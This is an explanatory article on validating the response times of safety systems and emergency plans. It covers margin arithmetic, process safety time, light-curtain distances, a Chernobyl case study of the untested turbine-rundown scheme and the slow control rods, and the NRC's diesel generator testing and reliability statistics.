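# Validating the response times of safety systems and emergency plans

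## What is a response-time claim, and why does safety depend on it?

A response-time claim is a statement in a safety argument that a protective action will be complete within a given time. For example, an engineer may claim that standby generators will be powering the emergency pumps ten seconds after a power failure, or a county may claim that it can evacuate a valley before a flood wave arrives. Safety depends on these claims because an action that comes too late may prevent no harm, even if the equipment works perfectly.

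These claims belong to a safety analysis, the part of a design in which engineers list what could go wrong, work out how each event would unfold and show that the protective measures keep the result tolerable. The IAEA (2025), the international nuclear agency, treats this analysis as part of a wider safety assessment that continues throughout a facility's life. Many analyses rely on a backup system, which takes over only when the normal equipment fails. Backup equipment takes time to start, so engineers have to quantify the delay. The test that ended in the 1986 Chernobyl accident concerned the delay before the emergency generators could carry their load.

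### The arithmetic

The time available runs from the start of a hazard until the moment when nobody can prevent the harm any longer. The time required is what the protection needs, counted from the same moment, to finish its work. The difference between them is the margin:

margin = time available − time required

time required = detection + decision + action + effect

Detection lasts until a sensor or a person registers the hazard. Decision may take an automatic controller a fraction of a second and a control-room crew many minutes. Action is the physical work, such as closing a valve. Effect is the time from the end of the action to the end of the danger, since a vessel stays hot for a while after its heating stops.

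The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) divides the time for human action more coarsely, into diagnosis and implementation. In its *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions in Response to Fire* (2007), diagnosis time covers examining the data and deciding to act. Implementation time covers the rest, including fetching tools, walking to the right room and checking that the action has worked.

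The effect term is easy to leave out. NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, which deals with response-time testing, defines the response time of an emergency safety feature as the time from when a monitored quantity passes its set point until the equipment can do its job, with valves in position and pumps at pressure. This includes the delays of starting the diesel generators and loading them in sequence. But for the system that trips a Westinghouse reactor, the defined time stops when the coils that hold the control rods lose their voltage. The accident analysis runs until the rods are fully in the core, so the time they take to fall has to come from another source.

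When a response time leaves almost no margin before the deadline, a small delay can make the outcome abruptly worse. A cooling pump that starts two seconds later than planned may be almost fully effective or useless, depending on where the deadline lies. After the Fukushima accident, the IAEA reinforced its requirements on margins against cliff-edge effects, in which a small change in conditions has this kind of result.

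### Process safety time, and when the clock starts

Chemical plants and refineries call the time available the process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a short definition from an association of industrial equipment users, defines it as the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic shutdown systems in the process industries, has almost the same definition and notes that the time is a property of the process alone. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* takes its definition from a related standard, IEC 61508, which ends the period sooner, at the deadline for completing the protective action. The time between those two end points is the effect term.

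The start of the period causes more trouble. Ed Marszal, a member of the IEC 61511 committee and president of the consultancy Kenexis, explains why using the example of a reactor that loses its cooling pump. The coolant keeps flowing for a while, heat builds up, the temperature drifts out of its normal range, and the metal sleeve around the thermometer has to warm through as well. The reading reaches the trip point, the value at which the safety system acts, only after all of this. The time before then counts towards the process safety time, but the safety system can't use any of it.

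The response time and the process safety time can be counted from the initial failure or from the moment the reading reaches the trip point, but both must start from the same event. Suppose a pump fails, the reading reaches the trip point 300 seconds later, and the vessel bursts at 320 seconds. The sensor and the controller take one second each, and a very large valve takes 30 seconds to close. The system needs 32 seconds after the reading reaches the trip point but has only 20, so the valve closes 12 seconds too late. Counting from the pump failure gives the same result if the detection term includes the 300 seconds of drift: 320 − (300 + 32) = −12. A designer who compares the system's 32 seconds with a process safety time of 320 seconds would wrongly see a tenfold reserve.

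Marszal reported in January 2025 that the committee planned a new term, "maximum equipment response time", for the shorter period that begins at the trip point. According to the summary of his podcast episode, the committee would retire "process safety time" altogether, but Marszal himself says the old term will stay because so many people use it. The set of standards that the IEC (2026) put on sale in February 2026 still contained the 2016 edition with its 2017 amendment, so the older wording was still current then. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining-industry magazine PTQ, makes its own distinction, splitting process safety time into the time to reach the trip point and the time left for the safety function.

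Nuclear documents have the same ambiguity. The NRC's 2007 guidance on fires counts the time available from the cue for the action, which may come well after the fire starts. In January 2008, a reviewer of an NRC draft on operator action wrote beside one of its limits, "Less than 30 minutes from what?" The reviewer wanted to know whether the half hour began with the event or with its detection, and nobody can test the claim without knowing that.

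How much margin is enough is also open to argument. A common rule of thumb in the process industries is that a safety system should respond within half the time available. Marszal rejects the rule and asks only that the whole function be faster than its limit. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, says the spare half leaves room for the equipment to slow down with age, as valves stick and sensors foul. (A SIF, or safety instrumented function, is one automatic protective action from sensor to valve.) A function that takes 10 seconds when new and slows by 10% of that original time each year takes 20 seconds after ten years. With clean fluids, Dearden suggests allowing about 2% a year, so a function could start at 16 seconds and still meet a 20-second limit a decade later. He offers these percentages "for want of anything better" and prefers measurements from the plant. That preference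 seems right, and because response times change with age, each measurement needs a date.

### A worked example: the light curtain

A light curtain is a set of light beams in front of a dangerous machine, such as a press. When a hand breaks a beam, the control system cuts the drive and the brake stops the machine. The curtain has to be far enough away that the machine stops before the hand reaches it.

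Designers take that distance from the standard ISO 13855. Its third edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), replaced the edition of 2010. Textbooks still print the older formula:

S = K × T + C

S is the distance in millimetres between the curtain and the danger zone, K is the speed of the approaching body in millimetres per second, and T is the time in seconds from the breaking of the beam to the safe state. C is an allowance for how far a hand can get past the beams before one of them responds. The current version, as given in Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, is:

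S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

According to the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation, DDS was formerly called C. Z covers further uncertainties, including measurement error and fading brake torque. K is 2,000 mm/s for a reaching arm and 1,600 mm/s for a walking person. S must be at least 100 mm.

If K is 2,000 mm/s, T is 0.15 seconds and both allowances are set to zero for simplicity, both formulas give 2,000 × 0.15, or 300 mm. In this example, the curtain and controls take 0.05 seconds and the brake takes 0.10. If the brake wears over some years and comes to need 0.20 seconds, T rises to 0.25 seconds and the curtain must stand at 500 mm.

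If nobody moves the beams, the hand still covers the 300 mm in 0.15 seconds, but the machine takes 0.25 seconds to stop. The margin is −0.10 seconds, which means the hand is in the danger zone for that long while the machine is still moving. An operator would probably notice nothing, because the beams still respond and the machine still stops. The change would be revealed only if someone measured the stopping time or reached into the danger zone before the machine stopped.

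The margin in this example was zero even at the start. The formula gives a minimum distance, and any caution in it comes from the assumed speed, the allowances and T. For a new machine, according to Pilz, the designer sets T either to the highest of ten measurements or to the sum of the controls' response time, the machine's stopping time and a tolerance factor. A sound figure for the new brake is not evidence about the worn one unless the tolerance covers the wear.

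### Where the times come from

Analysts can't melt a reactor core to measure how long it takes, so they usually calculate the time operators have to act. Prošek, Mavko and Čepin (2009), in *Estimation of Operator Action Time Windows by RELAP5/MOD3.3*, used a computer model of a reactor to estimate how long operators have before core damage becomes unavoidable. The quality of such an estimate depends on the model and on which accidents the analysts chose to simulate. The estimate also does not show whether any crew can act that fast.

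The time required often comes from a supplier's figure or a rule of thumb. Marszal, at Kenexis, starts from a general allowance of ten seconds for a whole shutdown function, with one second for the sensor, one for the controller and eight for the valve. Valves close at roughly an inch per second, so a six-inch valve fits within the allowance, a twelve-inch valve may not, and a thirty-inch valve can need half a minute. He tells engineers to confirm the allowance for every function and record the exceptions. Such figures describe equipment in general and do not prove how fast the installed valve moves in dirty fluid at the end of its service life.

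A component test checks the response time of one part at a time. In its evaluation of response-time testing, the NRC accepts a series of partial tests if they overlap or follow on from each other, so that together they cover the entire response. If the tests leave a gap, the time lost there is not recorded. According to a paper in the NRC's files on instrument tests, the tests are meant to detect changes beyond the limits assumed in the safety analysis, and the tester need not show that the instrument meets its design value.

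The NRC lets plants replace measurement with analysis for some components. This is partly based on an industry database of more than 4,200 response-time measurements, which contained no response-time failures. Where pressure transmitters had failed, routine checks and calibrations had caught the fault. This is good evidence for pressure sensors and switches, but weak evidence for diesel generators or large valves.

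When data are scarce, analysts ask experts. The NRC held two panel meetings in 2004 to decide how much extra time to allow for operators' actions during a fire. More recently, the NRC paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to study ways to estimate the probability that a task takes longer than the time available. A panel can consider complications that a calculation omits. But its answer is still an opinion about performance that none of its members has observed, and they may all share the same mistaken assumption.

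An end-to-end test runs the whole chain, from the first sign of the hazard to the completed protective effect, so it includes the delays between the parts. A single test does not show what would happen on another day. For this reason, the NRC's guidance on fires distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. A crew that completes an action within the available time once in three attempts has shown that it is feasible. The action is reliable only if different crews succeed dependably under somewhat varying conditions, and the number of trials needed to show this is a statistical question.

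### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification is right for the conditions in which people will use the system. Measuring the light curtain's 0.15 seconds and its 300 mm verifies the installation. Checking whether 2,000 mm/s is the right speed to design for is validation, and it can't be done by timing the machine.

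ISO bases its approach speeds on practical experience with walking and reaching. It excludes running, jumping and falling, and limits the standard to people aged 14 and over. A light curtain beside a slippery floor could therefore pass every measurement and still fail to protect a worker who trips towards the press.

Industries use terms such as "verified" and "validated" differently, which can mislead readers. When the NRC allows a plant to have a response time "verified" instead of measured, the plant analyses the component without timing it. The American Nuclear Society's standard *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) has separate methods for calculating, validating and tracking the times of manual actions. Readers of a safety document should check whether a "verified" time was actually measured.

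### Drills and exercises

Emergency planners also have their own terms for testing people and plans. A drill is practice for one emergency task or team; the California Hospital Association gives the example of a fire department practising decontamination. In the kind of exercise that matters for a response-time claim, all the organisations in an emergency plan practise the whole plan together. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates disaster response in the United States, uses the word "exercise" more broadly. Its *Continuum of Exercises* classes seminars, workshops, tabletops and games as discussion-based exercises, and drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises as operations-based. A report that an agency "held an exercise" may therefore refer to anything from a discussion to a mobilisation of people and equipment.

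The type of exercise determines which parts of the time required can be measured. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through a scenario. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *EP 1110-2-13* (1996) says this format involves "little attention to real-time" and doesn't truly test the participants' capabilities. It can expose a missing telephone number or conflicting plans between two agencies, but it doesn't produce a response time. A drill produces a real time for one step in the response.

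A functional exercise is easier to misread. According to the State of Tennessee's *Exercise Types*, managers work through the events in real time, but the organisers usually simulate the movement of people and equipment. The exercise can show how long a command centre takes to order an evacuation, but the script sets the buses' travel time, which may be most of the time an evacuation requires. A full-scale exercise puts responders in the field, so observers can time the journeys as well as the decisions. If the participants know the date in advance, the detection time they record will still be far too short.

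## What untested assumption lay behind the Chernobyl test?

The designers of the Chernobyl nuclear power station, in Soviet Ukraine, assumed that a turbine slowing down after a power failure could drive emergency pumps until the diesel generators were ready. The fourth reactor went into service in December 1983, although no one had shown that this worked. In the early hours of 26 April 1986, staff were testing it again when the reactor exploded.

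The main authority on the accident is the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7 after the advisory group that wrote it. The group's first account, in 1986, relied on a Soviet presentation that put almost all the blame on the operators. INSAG-7 shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design. It also contains two Soviet investigations from 1991, which disagree in places. N. A. Shteynberg chaired a commission for the state nuclear regulator, and A. A. Abagyan chaired a working group that included the directors of the institutes responsible for the reactor's design and physics.

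### From power failure to diesel power

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and the pumps that remove the heat need electricity. If the plant loses its outside supply and its own turbines stop at the same moment, the pumps depend on diesel generators. The diesels start in about 15 seconds, according to popular accounts, but can't carry a heavy load right away. According to the website Chernobyl Gallery, they take 60 to 75 seconds to reach full speed and the 5.5 megawatts that a main pump requires.

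The turbine was meant to fill this gap. When its steam supply stops, the turbine is still spinning at about 3,000 turns per minute together with its generator. The energy stored in that rotation is:

E = ½ × I × ω²

I is the moment of inertia, which depends on the mass of the rotating parts and how far that mass lies from the axis, and ω is the speed of rotation. Because the speed is squared, a turbine that has slowed to 70% of its original speed has lost about half its kinetic energy. The generator's voltage falls too, unless a regulator compensates by strengthening the rotor's magnetic field (the excitation). Pump motors need a minimum voltage, so they can stop pumping effectively well before the turbine stops. Knowing the stored energy therefore wasn't enough, and engineers had to measure how long the voltage held up.

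According to Chernobyl Gallery, analysis indicated that the turbine might run the pumps for 45 seconds. The diesel delay was 60 to 75 seconds, so there would be a gap in power of 15 to 30 seconds even if the scheme worked perfectly. However, the diesels may have taken on their load in steps, as one was supposed to do in the 1986 test, in which case some pumps could have had diesel power before the engine reached full output.

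Loading in steps might also explain why other sources give a shorter delay. Bowdoin College's *The Chernobyl Accident*, a university course page, gives 20 to 30 seconds for the diesels to supply the cooling pumps. The shorter figure may be the time until a diesel takes its first load, and the longer one the time until it can run a main pump, but this is a guess. WISE, an anti-nuclear information service, gives twenty seconds but links it to the travel time of the control rods, a separate matter. In July 1986 a Soviet spokesman spoke of "40 to 45 minutes" of generator power, presumably meaning seconds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Turbine Tests Blamed for Nuclear Fire*. These are all secondary accounts, and the true length of the gap remains uncertain.

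### Which accident was the turbine for?

According to the Soviet investigations, the design required the slowing turbine to power the feedwater pumps of one part of the emergency core cooling system during a design-basis accident with a total loss of power. A design-basis accident is one that a plant must by rule be designed to withstand. For this type of reactor, the RBMK, it was the rupture of a large pipe that distributes cooling water from the main pumps. Water would then escape from the circuit while the pumps that could replace it had no electricity. Many descriptions present the scheme as protection against a power failure alone. *Sequence of Events*, published by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, refers to "a loss of station power".

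Some people argue that the turbine was needed only for this combination, because the main pumps are heavy enough for their inertia to keep them turning through a simple power failure. The IAEA volume provides separate evidence for the same conclusion. It quotes the safety report of a sister plant at Smolensk, in which the turbine-driven pumps feed water to "the damaged part" of the circuit. For the 1986 test, the staff also fitted a special button to simulate the signal of a design-basis accident.

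The original proposal, which the commission traces to a letter of November 1976, was broader. The reactor's chief design engineer wanted the turbine to power both the main circulation pumps and the feedwater pumps, so that water would keep moving through the core. The tests used the main circulation pumps as a load. But in the formal safety argument, the turbine was meant to help during a pipe break that coincided with a power failure. Such an accident is so rare that years of normal operation would provide almost no evidence of whether the scheme worked, leaving a deliberate test as the only practical check.

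### The earlier attempts and the signed document

The staff made their first recorded attempt in 1982 on the station's third reactor. The generator could not maintain the required electrical output for long enough, and the engineers concluded that its excitation had to be better regulated. Chornobyl NPP (2015), the station's own website, reports the same result and adds that no other plant with this reactor type ran such tests after entering service. The other plants were therefore relying on a response-time claim that had failed the only test made by then.

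According to *Prelude*, a post on a blog about the accident, the missing results kept coming up in compliance audits. The plant brought in Dontekhenergo, a state enterprise, to fit an improved regulating unit. Further tests followed in 1984 and 1985. The 1982 and 1984 programmes connected the turbine to one main pump on each side of the reactor, and from 1985 the programmes connected it to two on each side.

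Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the 1986 test, later wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the earlier tests had given unsatisfactory results. Details of the 1984 test are scarce, and accounts of the 1985 test conflict. According to a separate article in Nuclear Engineering International, the voltage fell too quickly in 1985, so engineers developed two new regulator designs to try the following year. *Prelude* reports that the staff thought the November 1985 test had succeeded, but the oscilloscope recorded nothing because of either human error or a fault. In both accounts, the plant still had no evidence it could show an auditor.

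According to WISE, the verdict in the 1987 trial of six people held responsible for the accident said that the plant's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, signed a document on 31 December 1983 declaring that all the tests had been successful. This claim rests on one secondary account of the verdict, but the commission independently confirms that the fourth reactor entered service in December 1983 without a test of the turbine under the required conditions. If the verdict is right, Bryukhanov certified a protective measure that nobody had tested on the fourth reactor and that had failed on the neighbouring one.

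### The test on 26 April 1986

The staff began reducing the reactor's power at 01:06 on 25 April. At 14:00 the regional grid controller asked them to postpone the test, and they did not resume the reduction until 23:10. In the meantime the reactor ran at about half power with its emergency core cooling system disconnected. The IAEA's advisers considered the long disconnection a sign of poor safety culture, but they did not think it affected the accident.

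After a reactor's power is reduced, xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons, builds up in the fuel and tends to suppress the nuclear reaction. Operators compensate by withdrawing control rods, which also absorb neutrons. They track how much absorption the inserted rods still provide using the operating reactivity margin, expressed as an equivalent number of rods. The plant's rules required them to shut the reactor down if the margin fell to 15 rods.

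The postponement alone does not explain the state of the reactor that night. The margin had already fallen to 13.2 rods at 07:10, seven hours before the controller's request, and by 23:10 it had recovered to 26. The decisive deterioration began at 00:28, when the reactor's heat output dropped from about 500 megawatts to 30 while the operators were switching between control systems. They withdrew more rods to raise the output but reached only 200 megawatts, although the test plan called for 700. Calculations after the accident put the margin at about eight rods.

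The operators probably did not know this figure. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and needed 10 to 15 minutes for each cycle of measurements. Within the total response time, detection alone took far longer than the accident that followed.

All eight main circulation pumps were running. Four were to slow down with the turbine, while the other four stayed on a normal power supply so that the core would still have cooling after the test, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The water entering the core was only about 3°C below its boiling point. In an RBMK under these conditions, extra steam speeds up the nuclear reaction because steam absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, and the added power then makes more steam.

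The commission reconstructed the final minute from the plant's recordings:

| Clock time | Seconds after the steam valves closed | Event |
|---|---:|---|
| 01:23:04 | 0 | The turbine's steam valves close and the test begins |
| 01:23:10 | 6 | Someone presses the button that simulates a design-basis accident |
| 01:23:40 | 36 | An operator presses the emergency shutdown button |
| 01:23:43 | 39 | Alarms register excessive power and an excessively fast rise |
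| 01:23:46 | 42 | The first two test pumps disconnect, and the other two follow half a second later |
| 01:23:49 | 45 | An alarm registers high pressure around the core, a sign of a ruptured fuel channel |

Severe shocks followed at about 01:24.

The recordings offer some evidence that the turbine scheme worked. According to the commission, total coolant flow fell by only 10–15% in the first 35 seconds with pumps running on a turbine without steam, and the readings gave no reason to intervene before the operator pressed the shutdown button. Dyatlov, replying to the IAEA's account in Nuclear Engineering International, gives a fall of 10% over 36 seconds.

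Total flow makes the result look better than it was, however, because half the pumps were on a normal supply and their flow rose slightly during the test. If the two groups had started with equal shares, the four pumps on the turbine must have lost at least 20–30% of their flow. The working group, using the oscillograph, reports that these pumps ran on the turbine for 36.2 seconds, whereas the commission's times give 42 seconds from the closing of the valves. The two figures probably start from different events, since the difference is close to the delay before someone pressed the simulation button. Both are short of the expected 45 seconds. The test was promising for the new regulator, but it did not prove that the turbine could supply power until the diesels took over in a real pipe break.

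### The 18-second shutdown

Emergency shutdown was also slow. The shutdown button sent the control rods down into a 7-metre-high core at 0.4 metres per second, so a fully withdrawn rod needed 7 ÷ 0.4 = 17.5 seconds. This agrees with the IAEA's figure of 18 seconds, and the commission gives 18 to 21. The cooling water in each rod's narrow channel resisted its movement, like the fluid in a shock absorber.

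The slow shutdown was partly deliberate. These reactors supplied so much of their regions' electricity that the designers did not want every emergency signal to cause a sudden loss of power. Their technical documents called the traditional rapid shutdown unacceptable, and they chose a controlled reduction in power for most emergencies. Soviet experts still argued in 1986 that the large number of rods made up for their slow movement. The commission rejected this argument and presumed that nobody had worked out how fast the rods needed to move.

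The insertion time was also the wrong measure of protection, because it described when the rods would arrive rather than when the reaction would slow down. Most rods had a graphite section hanging below the absorbing part. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod descended, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction in the lower part of the core sped up before the absorbing section reached it. Engineers call this effect a positive scram (a scram is an emergency shutdown).

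The more rods the operators had already withdrawn, the more this delayed the protective effect. Research after the accident found that with a margin of about 30 rods, the shutdown system had a strong braking effect. With 15 rods, the lowest margin the rules allowed, the effect was weak for the first six seconds. With seven rods, close to the estimate for that night, the system accelerated the reaction for the first eight seconds and could set off a runaway, even though the rods moved at the same speed.

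Within three seconds of the operator pressing the button, alarms showed that power was rising dangerously. Within nine seconds, there were signs of a ruptured fuel channel. At 0.4 metres per second, the rods would have travelled 3.6 metres by then, about half the height of the core. This fits the commission's reconstruction, in which the damage jammed them halfway down. Full insertion would have taken 18 seconds, so the margin before the first sign of rupture was 9 − 18 = −9 seconds. Faster rods alone might not have been enough, since inserting them increased reactivity at first.

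Engineers had known about both weaknesses. After an accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975, the Kurchatov Institute, which was responsible for the reactor's physics, called for an additional, faster shutdown system. The plants did not get one until after the Chernobyl accident. In November and December 1983, physicists found the positive scram effect in start-up experiments at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's own fourth reactor. The Chernobyl experiments took place within weeks of the document that declared all tests successful.

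The physicists warned that an emergency shutdown might add reactivity after a reduction to half power, for example when one turbine was switched off, and that further analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. In 1984 the chief design engineer told the plants that he intended to limit the number of fully withdrawn rods to 150 and keep the others at least half a metre inside the core. According to the IAEA, nobody imposed these restrictions, apparently because many people believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

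After the accident, Soviet engineers replaced the rods with a design that left no water column beneath the graphite, and cut the full insertion time from 18 to 12 seconds. They also added a separate system of 24 fast rods, intended to produce a strong braking effect in less than 2.5 seconds. The IAEA's advisers reported these changes as the Soviet authorities had described them, and did not claim to have timed the rods themselves. Twelve seconds would still have been too slow on the night of the accident, so the new rod design and the fast system were more important than the shorter insertion time.

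### What did the missing test cause?

The staff were testing the turbine scheme in April 1986 because it had not been proven before the plant opened, but that does not explain why the reactor exploded. No pipe had broken and the plant still had outside power, so nobody's safety depended on the turbine that night.

The slowing pumps may have contributed to the accident. The IAEA's advisers wrote that the reduced flow created more steam and was at least part of the cause. The commission considered this effect negligible, found no increase in power before the operator pressed the button, and named pressing the button as the initiating event. The advisers came close to this view, calling the insertion of the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor", but said the exact trigger was not known for certain.

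Their caution seems right, because the calculations are uncertain. The working group compared three computer models of the accident, in which the peak power ranged from 3.5 to about 80 times its initial value. None reproduced the alarms that went off three seconds after the button was pressed. Researchers at the institute that had designed the reactor argued that the rods alone could not have done enough damage and that something else, such as a disturbance in the pumps, must have contributed. The commission replied that nobody had produced quantitative proof of any such factor in four years of investigation.

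A similar accident could have happened without a turbine test. The commission described an automatic power reduction from full power, starting with a permitted margin of 26 rods. About an hour later, the reactor could have been running at 200 to 300 megawatts with a margin below 15 rods, and trying to shut it down could have had the same result. The reactor's design was therefore a more fundamental cause than the missing test.

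However, the delay in testing made the test more dangerous. A new RBMK core contained about 240 extra neutron absorbers, and with these in place steam slowed the reaction down. Operators removed the absorbers as the fuel aged, and steam then sped the reaction up. By April 1986 the fourth reactor had only one absorber left. If the plant had tested the turbine before commercial operation, as the commission thought it should have, the reactor would have been much more stable. The test would still have carried some risk, because the control rods already had their flaw in 1983.

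The test helped to create the hazard in 1986. It required low power, where the reactor was least stable and the operators' instruments were poorest. The extra pumps, a precaution to keep the core cool, pushed the flow above normal and reduced the margin against boiling in the pumps. The IAEA's advisers thought the high flow also made the core more sensitive to a disturbance, although the commission suspected the extra pumps had, if anything, hindered the runaway. The staff also blocked the automatic shutdown that would normally follow the loss of both turbines. In 1986 the advisers wrote that this shutdown would have saved the reactor. By 1992 they thought it might have destroyed the reactor 36 seconds earlier, because it would have inserted the same rods into the same core.

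The staff treated the test as mainly electrical, and according to the commission, national safety regulations did not require them to seek approval from the reactor's designers or the regulator. The programme focused on how the generator would behave, although the danger lay in how the changes would affect the core. The commission did not object in principle to testing the emergency conditions as realistically as possible, but the people who wrote the programme did not know how the reactor would behave under those conditions.

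The IAEA's advisers criticized the operators most strongly for going ahead with the test at 200 megawatts. When the staff could not reach the planned 700, they changed the test conditions on the spot. The advisers say that in such a case the test should stop while people evaluate any proposed change through a process planned in advance.

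## How are the response times of backup equipment proved?

At Chernobyl, a slowing turbine was supposed to supply power until the diesel generators were ready. American nuclear plants limit this delay by using diesels that can start in about ten seconds, and they test them on a fixed schedule. The schedule is a compromise, because frequent fast starts wear the engines out. On the Deepwater Horizon offshore drilling rig, however, weekly tests failed to reveal serious faults in the emergency controls.

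### Where the ten-second limit comes from

The NRC publishes model operating rules for each main type of American reactor and explains the reasons for each test. Its *AC Sources* (2001), which covers Babcock & Wilcox plants, gives a diesel generator ten seconds to start, reach its rated speed and voltage, and connect to the wiring that feeds the emergency equipment. The ten seconds begin when instruments detect low voltage on that wiring. The figure is in square brackets because each plant has to fill in its own.

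The limit comes from the same kind of design-basis accident that the Chernobyl turbine was meant for, a large pipe break combined with a loss of outside power. Analysts also assume that one more piece of equipment fails, possibly a diesel. The emergency pumps must still start early enough to keep the fuel within its design limits, and the time allowed for this includes the diesel's ten seconds.

Starting every motor at once would overload the generator, so an automatic sequencer connects the loads in steps. All the necessary equipment should have power within about a minute. The NRC gives five seconds as a typical step for the largest load. If every step took five seconds, the third pump in the queue would get power 20 seconds after the low-voltage signal, and it would then need time to reach full flow. If the engine took 13 seconds to start instead of 10, every pump would get power three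 seconds late.

The ten-second limit therefore depends on what analysts assume about one accident. If the NRC let a plant assume a smaller break, or no simultaneous power failure, the diesel might be allowed more time. Anyone checking a particular plant needs its current rules, because the 2001 explanation belongs to Revision 2 of the model text, and NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* lists Revision 5 as current.

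### What the routine tests cover

The 2001 text sets three main intervals for testing the diesels:

| Interval | Main test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 31 days | Start the engine, then run it for at least an hour at the largest load expected in an accident | The ten-second limit does not apply if staff use a slower start to spare the engine, and they may add the load gradually |
| 184 days | Start the engine and reach the required voltage and frequency within ten seconds | The emergency pumps do not have to start |
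| 18 months, to fit the refuelling cycle | Simulate a loss of outside power and an accident signal together | Some pumps and valves do not operate as they would in an accident |

The monthly test provides most of the data on whether the diesel engine starts and carries its load, but it may provide none on whether the engine meets the time limit. The diesel also runs in parallel with the outside grid during this test, which helps keep its voltage and frequency steady, but in the accident it would run without the grid.

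The refuelling-outage test checks the connections between the parts. The controls have to detect the low voltage, disconnect the ordinary equipment, start the diesel and connect the emergency equipment in the right order. If the sequencer connected two large pumps at once, it could overload the generator during this test, but the same fault would not affect the timed start. The test disturbs the power supply and could set off safety systems, so plants normally do it with the reactor shut down, whereas the Chernobyl staff tested their turbine with the reactor running.

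Even the refuelling-outage test doesn't cover the whole response. Staff may not want to open the valves that inject water into the reactor, and they can't run the high-pressure injection system at full flow. The NRC accepts overlapping partial tests here too. Together, these tests can show that power reaches the right equipment on time, but whether the water then cools the core in time still has to be calculated.

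### How testing damaged the engines

In December 1983 the NRC wrote to all operating plants about a problem with its testing requirements. NRC's *Fast Cold Starts of Diesel Generators* (1983) describes a fast cold start as one in which the engine accelerates and takes on load rapidly without first being oiled or warmed. Many people in the industry worried that testing engines this way was wearing them out. The NRC's staff shared the concern but lacked enough evidence to decide whether to reduce the tests. They asked each plant how many fast cold starts its engines had made in the past year, and how many of those were for tests, maintenance or real emergencies.

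By July 1984 the NRC staff had concluded that the tests did cause premature wear. In *Proposed Staff Actions to Improve and Maintain Diesel Generator Reliability* (1984), also known as Generic Letter 84-15, they asked plants to describe, under oath and within 90 days, how they already avoided fast cold starts or intended to reduce them, but did not order plants to do fewer tests. Oyster Creek, a plant in New Jersey, told the NRC that it had decided to cut its fast starts from monthly to quarterly once it had fitted and tested new governors, the devices that control engine speed. The 2001 model rules reduced the frequency further, to one timed start every 184 days, and cited the letter as the reason.

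Some direct evidence linked fast starts to engine damage. According to a notice from the NRC, Detroit Edison blamed an engine failure at its Fermi plant on poor lubrication during fast starts. Plant workers had to operate the pre-start oiling system by hand, so an automatic start in an emergency would presumably have happened without it. *Results of Diesel Generator Aging Study*, a memo by Beckjord, the NRC's director of research, summarised a laboratory's study of how diesels age and listed the "negative influence" of fast-start testing as a regulatory issue. Detroit Edison's diagnosis is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the staff's conclusion and the study.

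The wear also mattered in power failures without a pipe break. The staff wrote the 1984 letter while studying station blackout, in which a plant loses both its outside supply and its emergency generators. Diesel reliability was one of the main influences on that risk. A power failure alone must be at least as common as a power failure combined with a large pipe break. Without the pipe break, a diesel that starts in 20 seconds would probably be much more useful than one that doesn't start. Testing for the rarer accident was making the diesels less reliable in the more common one.

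Reducing the tests was probably right, but it left less evidence for the ten-second claim. Staff may also oil an engine shortly before a timed test, which they couldn't do before a sudden accident. The NRC partly compensates by having plants track over time how long an engine takes to reach steady running. An engine that once took seven seconds to start and now takes nine still passes, but it has lost two of its three seconds of margin.

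### How many successful starts are enough?

According to NRC's *Item B-56*, reports from operating plants indicated that emergency diesels started about 94% of the time when needed. The goal for new plants was 99%. It takes many tests to distinguish a diesel with 94% reliability from one with 99%, because the less reliable diesel still has a 29% chance of starting 20 times in a row.

Suppose that an engine's true reliability is R and that each start is independent of the others. The chance of n successes in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. If this chance is 5% or less, a perfect record would be a surprising result for an engine with that reliability, and even more surprising for a worse one. The tester can then claim a reliability of at least R with 95% confidence:

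Rⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(R)

For R = 0.95, this gives 58.4, so the tester needs 59 starts. The table also shows how long one engine would take to build up each record at the two testing intervals in the 2001 rules.

| Reliability claimed | Starts needed with no failures | Years at one start every 31 days | Years at one start every 184 days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 59 | 5 | 30 |
| 97.5% | 119 | 10 | 60 |
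| 99% | 299 | 25 | 151 |

The 95% confidence describes the test procedure. An engine with a reliability below 95% would complete 59 starts without failure in fewer than one in 20 such tests. This is not the same as a 95% probability that a particular engine is reliable enough, which would also depend on what the tester knew beforehand. The tester must fix the number of starts in advance. If the plan allows one failure, the same claim requires 93 starts instead of 59.

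The same calculation works for response times if a start counts as a success only when it takes ten seconds or less. Then 59 successes in a row support the claim that at least 95% of starts are within the limit, however the times are distributed. If the tester records the times, the slowest of the 59 is also a reasonable upper estimate for 95% of all starts, because the chance that all 59 fall within the fastest 95% is only 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. But the test doesn't establish how long the remaining starts would take. They might take eleven seconds or never finish.

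Designers can use ten measurements for a light curtain, but that is much weaker evidence. Ten successes support a claimed success rate of only 74% at the same confidence. That may be enough for a brake whose stopping time hardly varies, but it isn't good evidence about rare delays.

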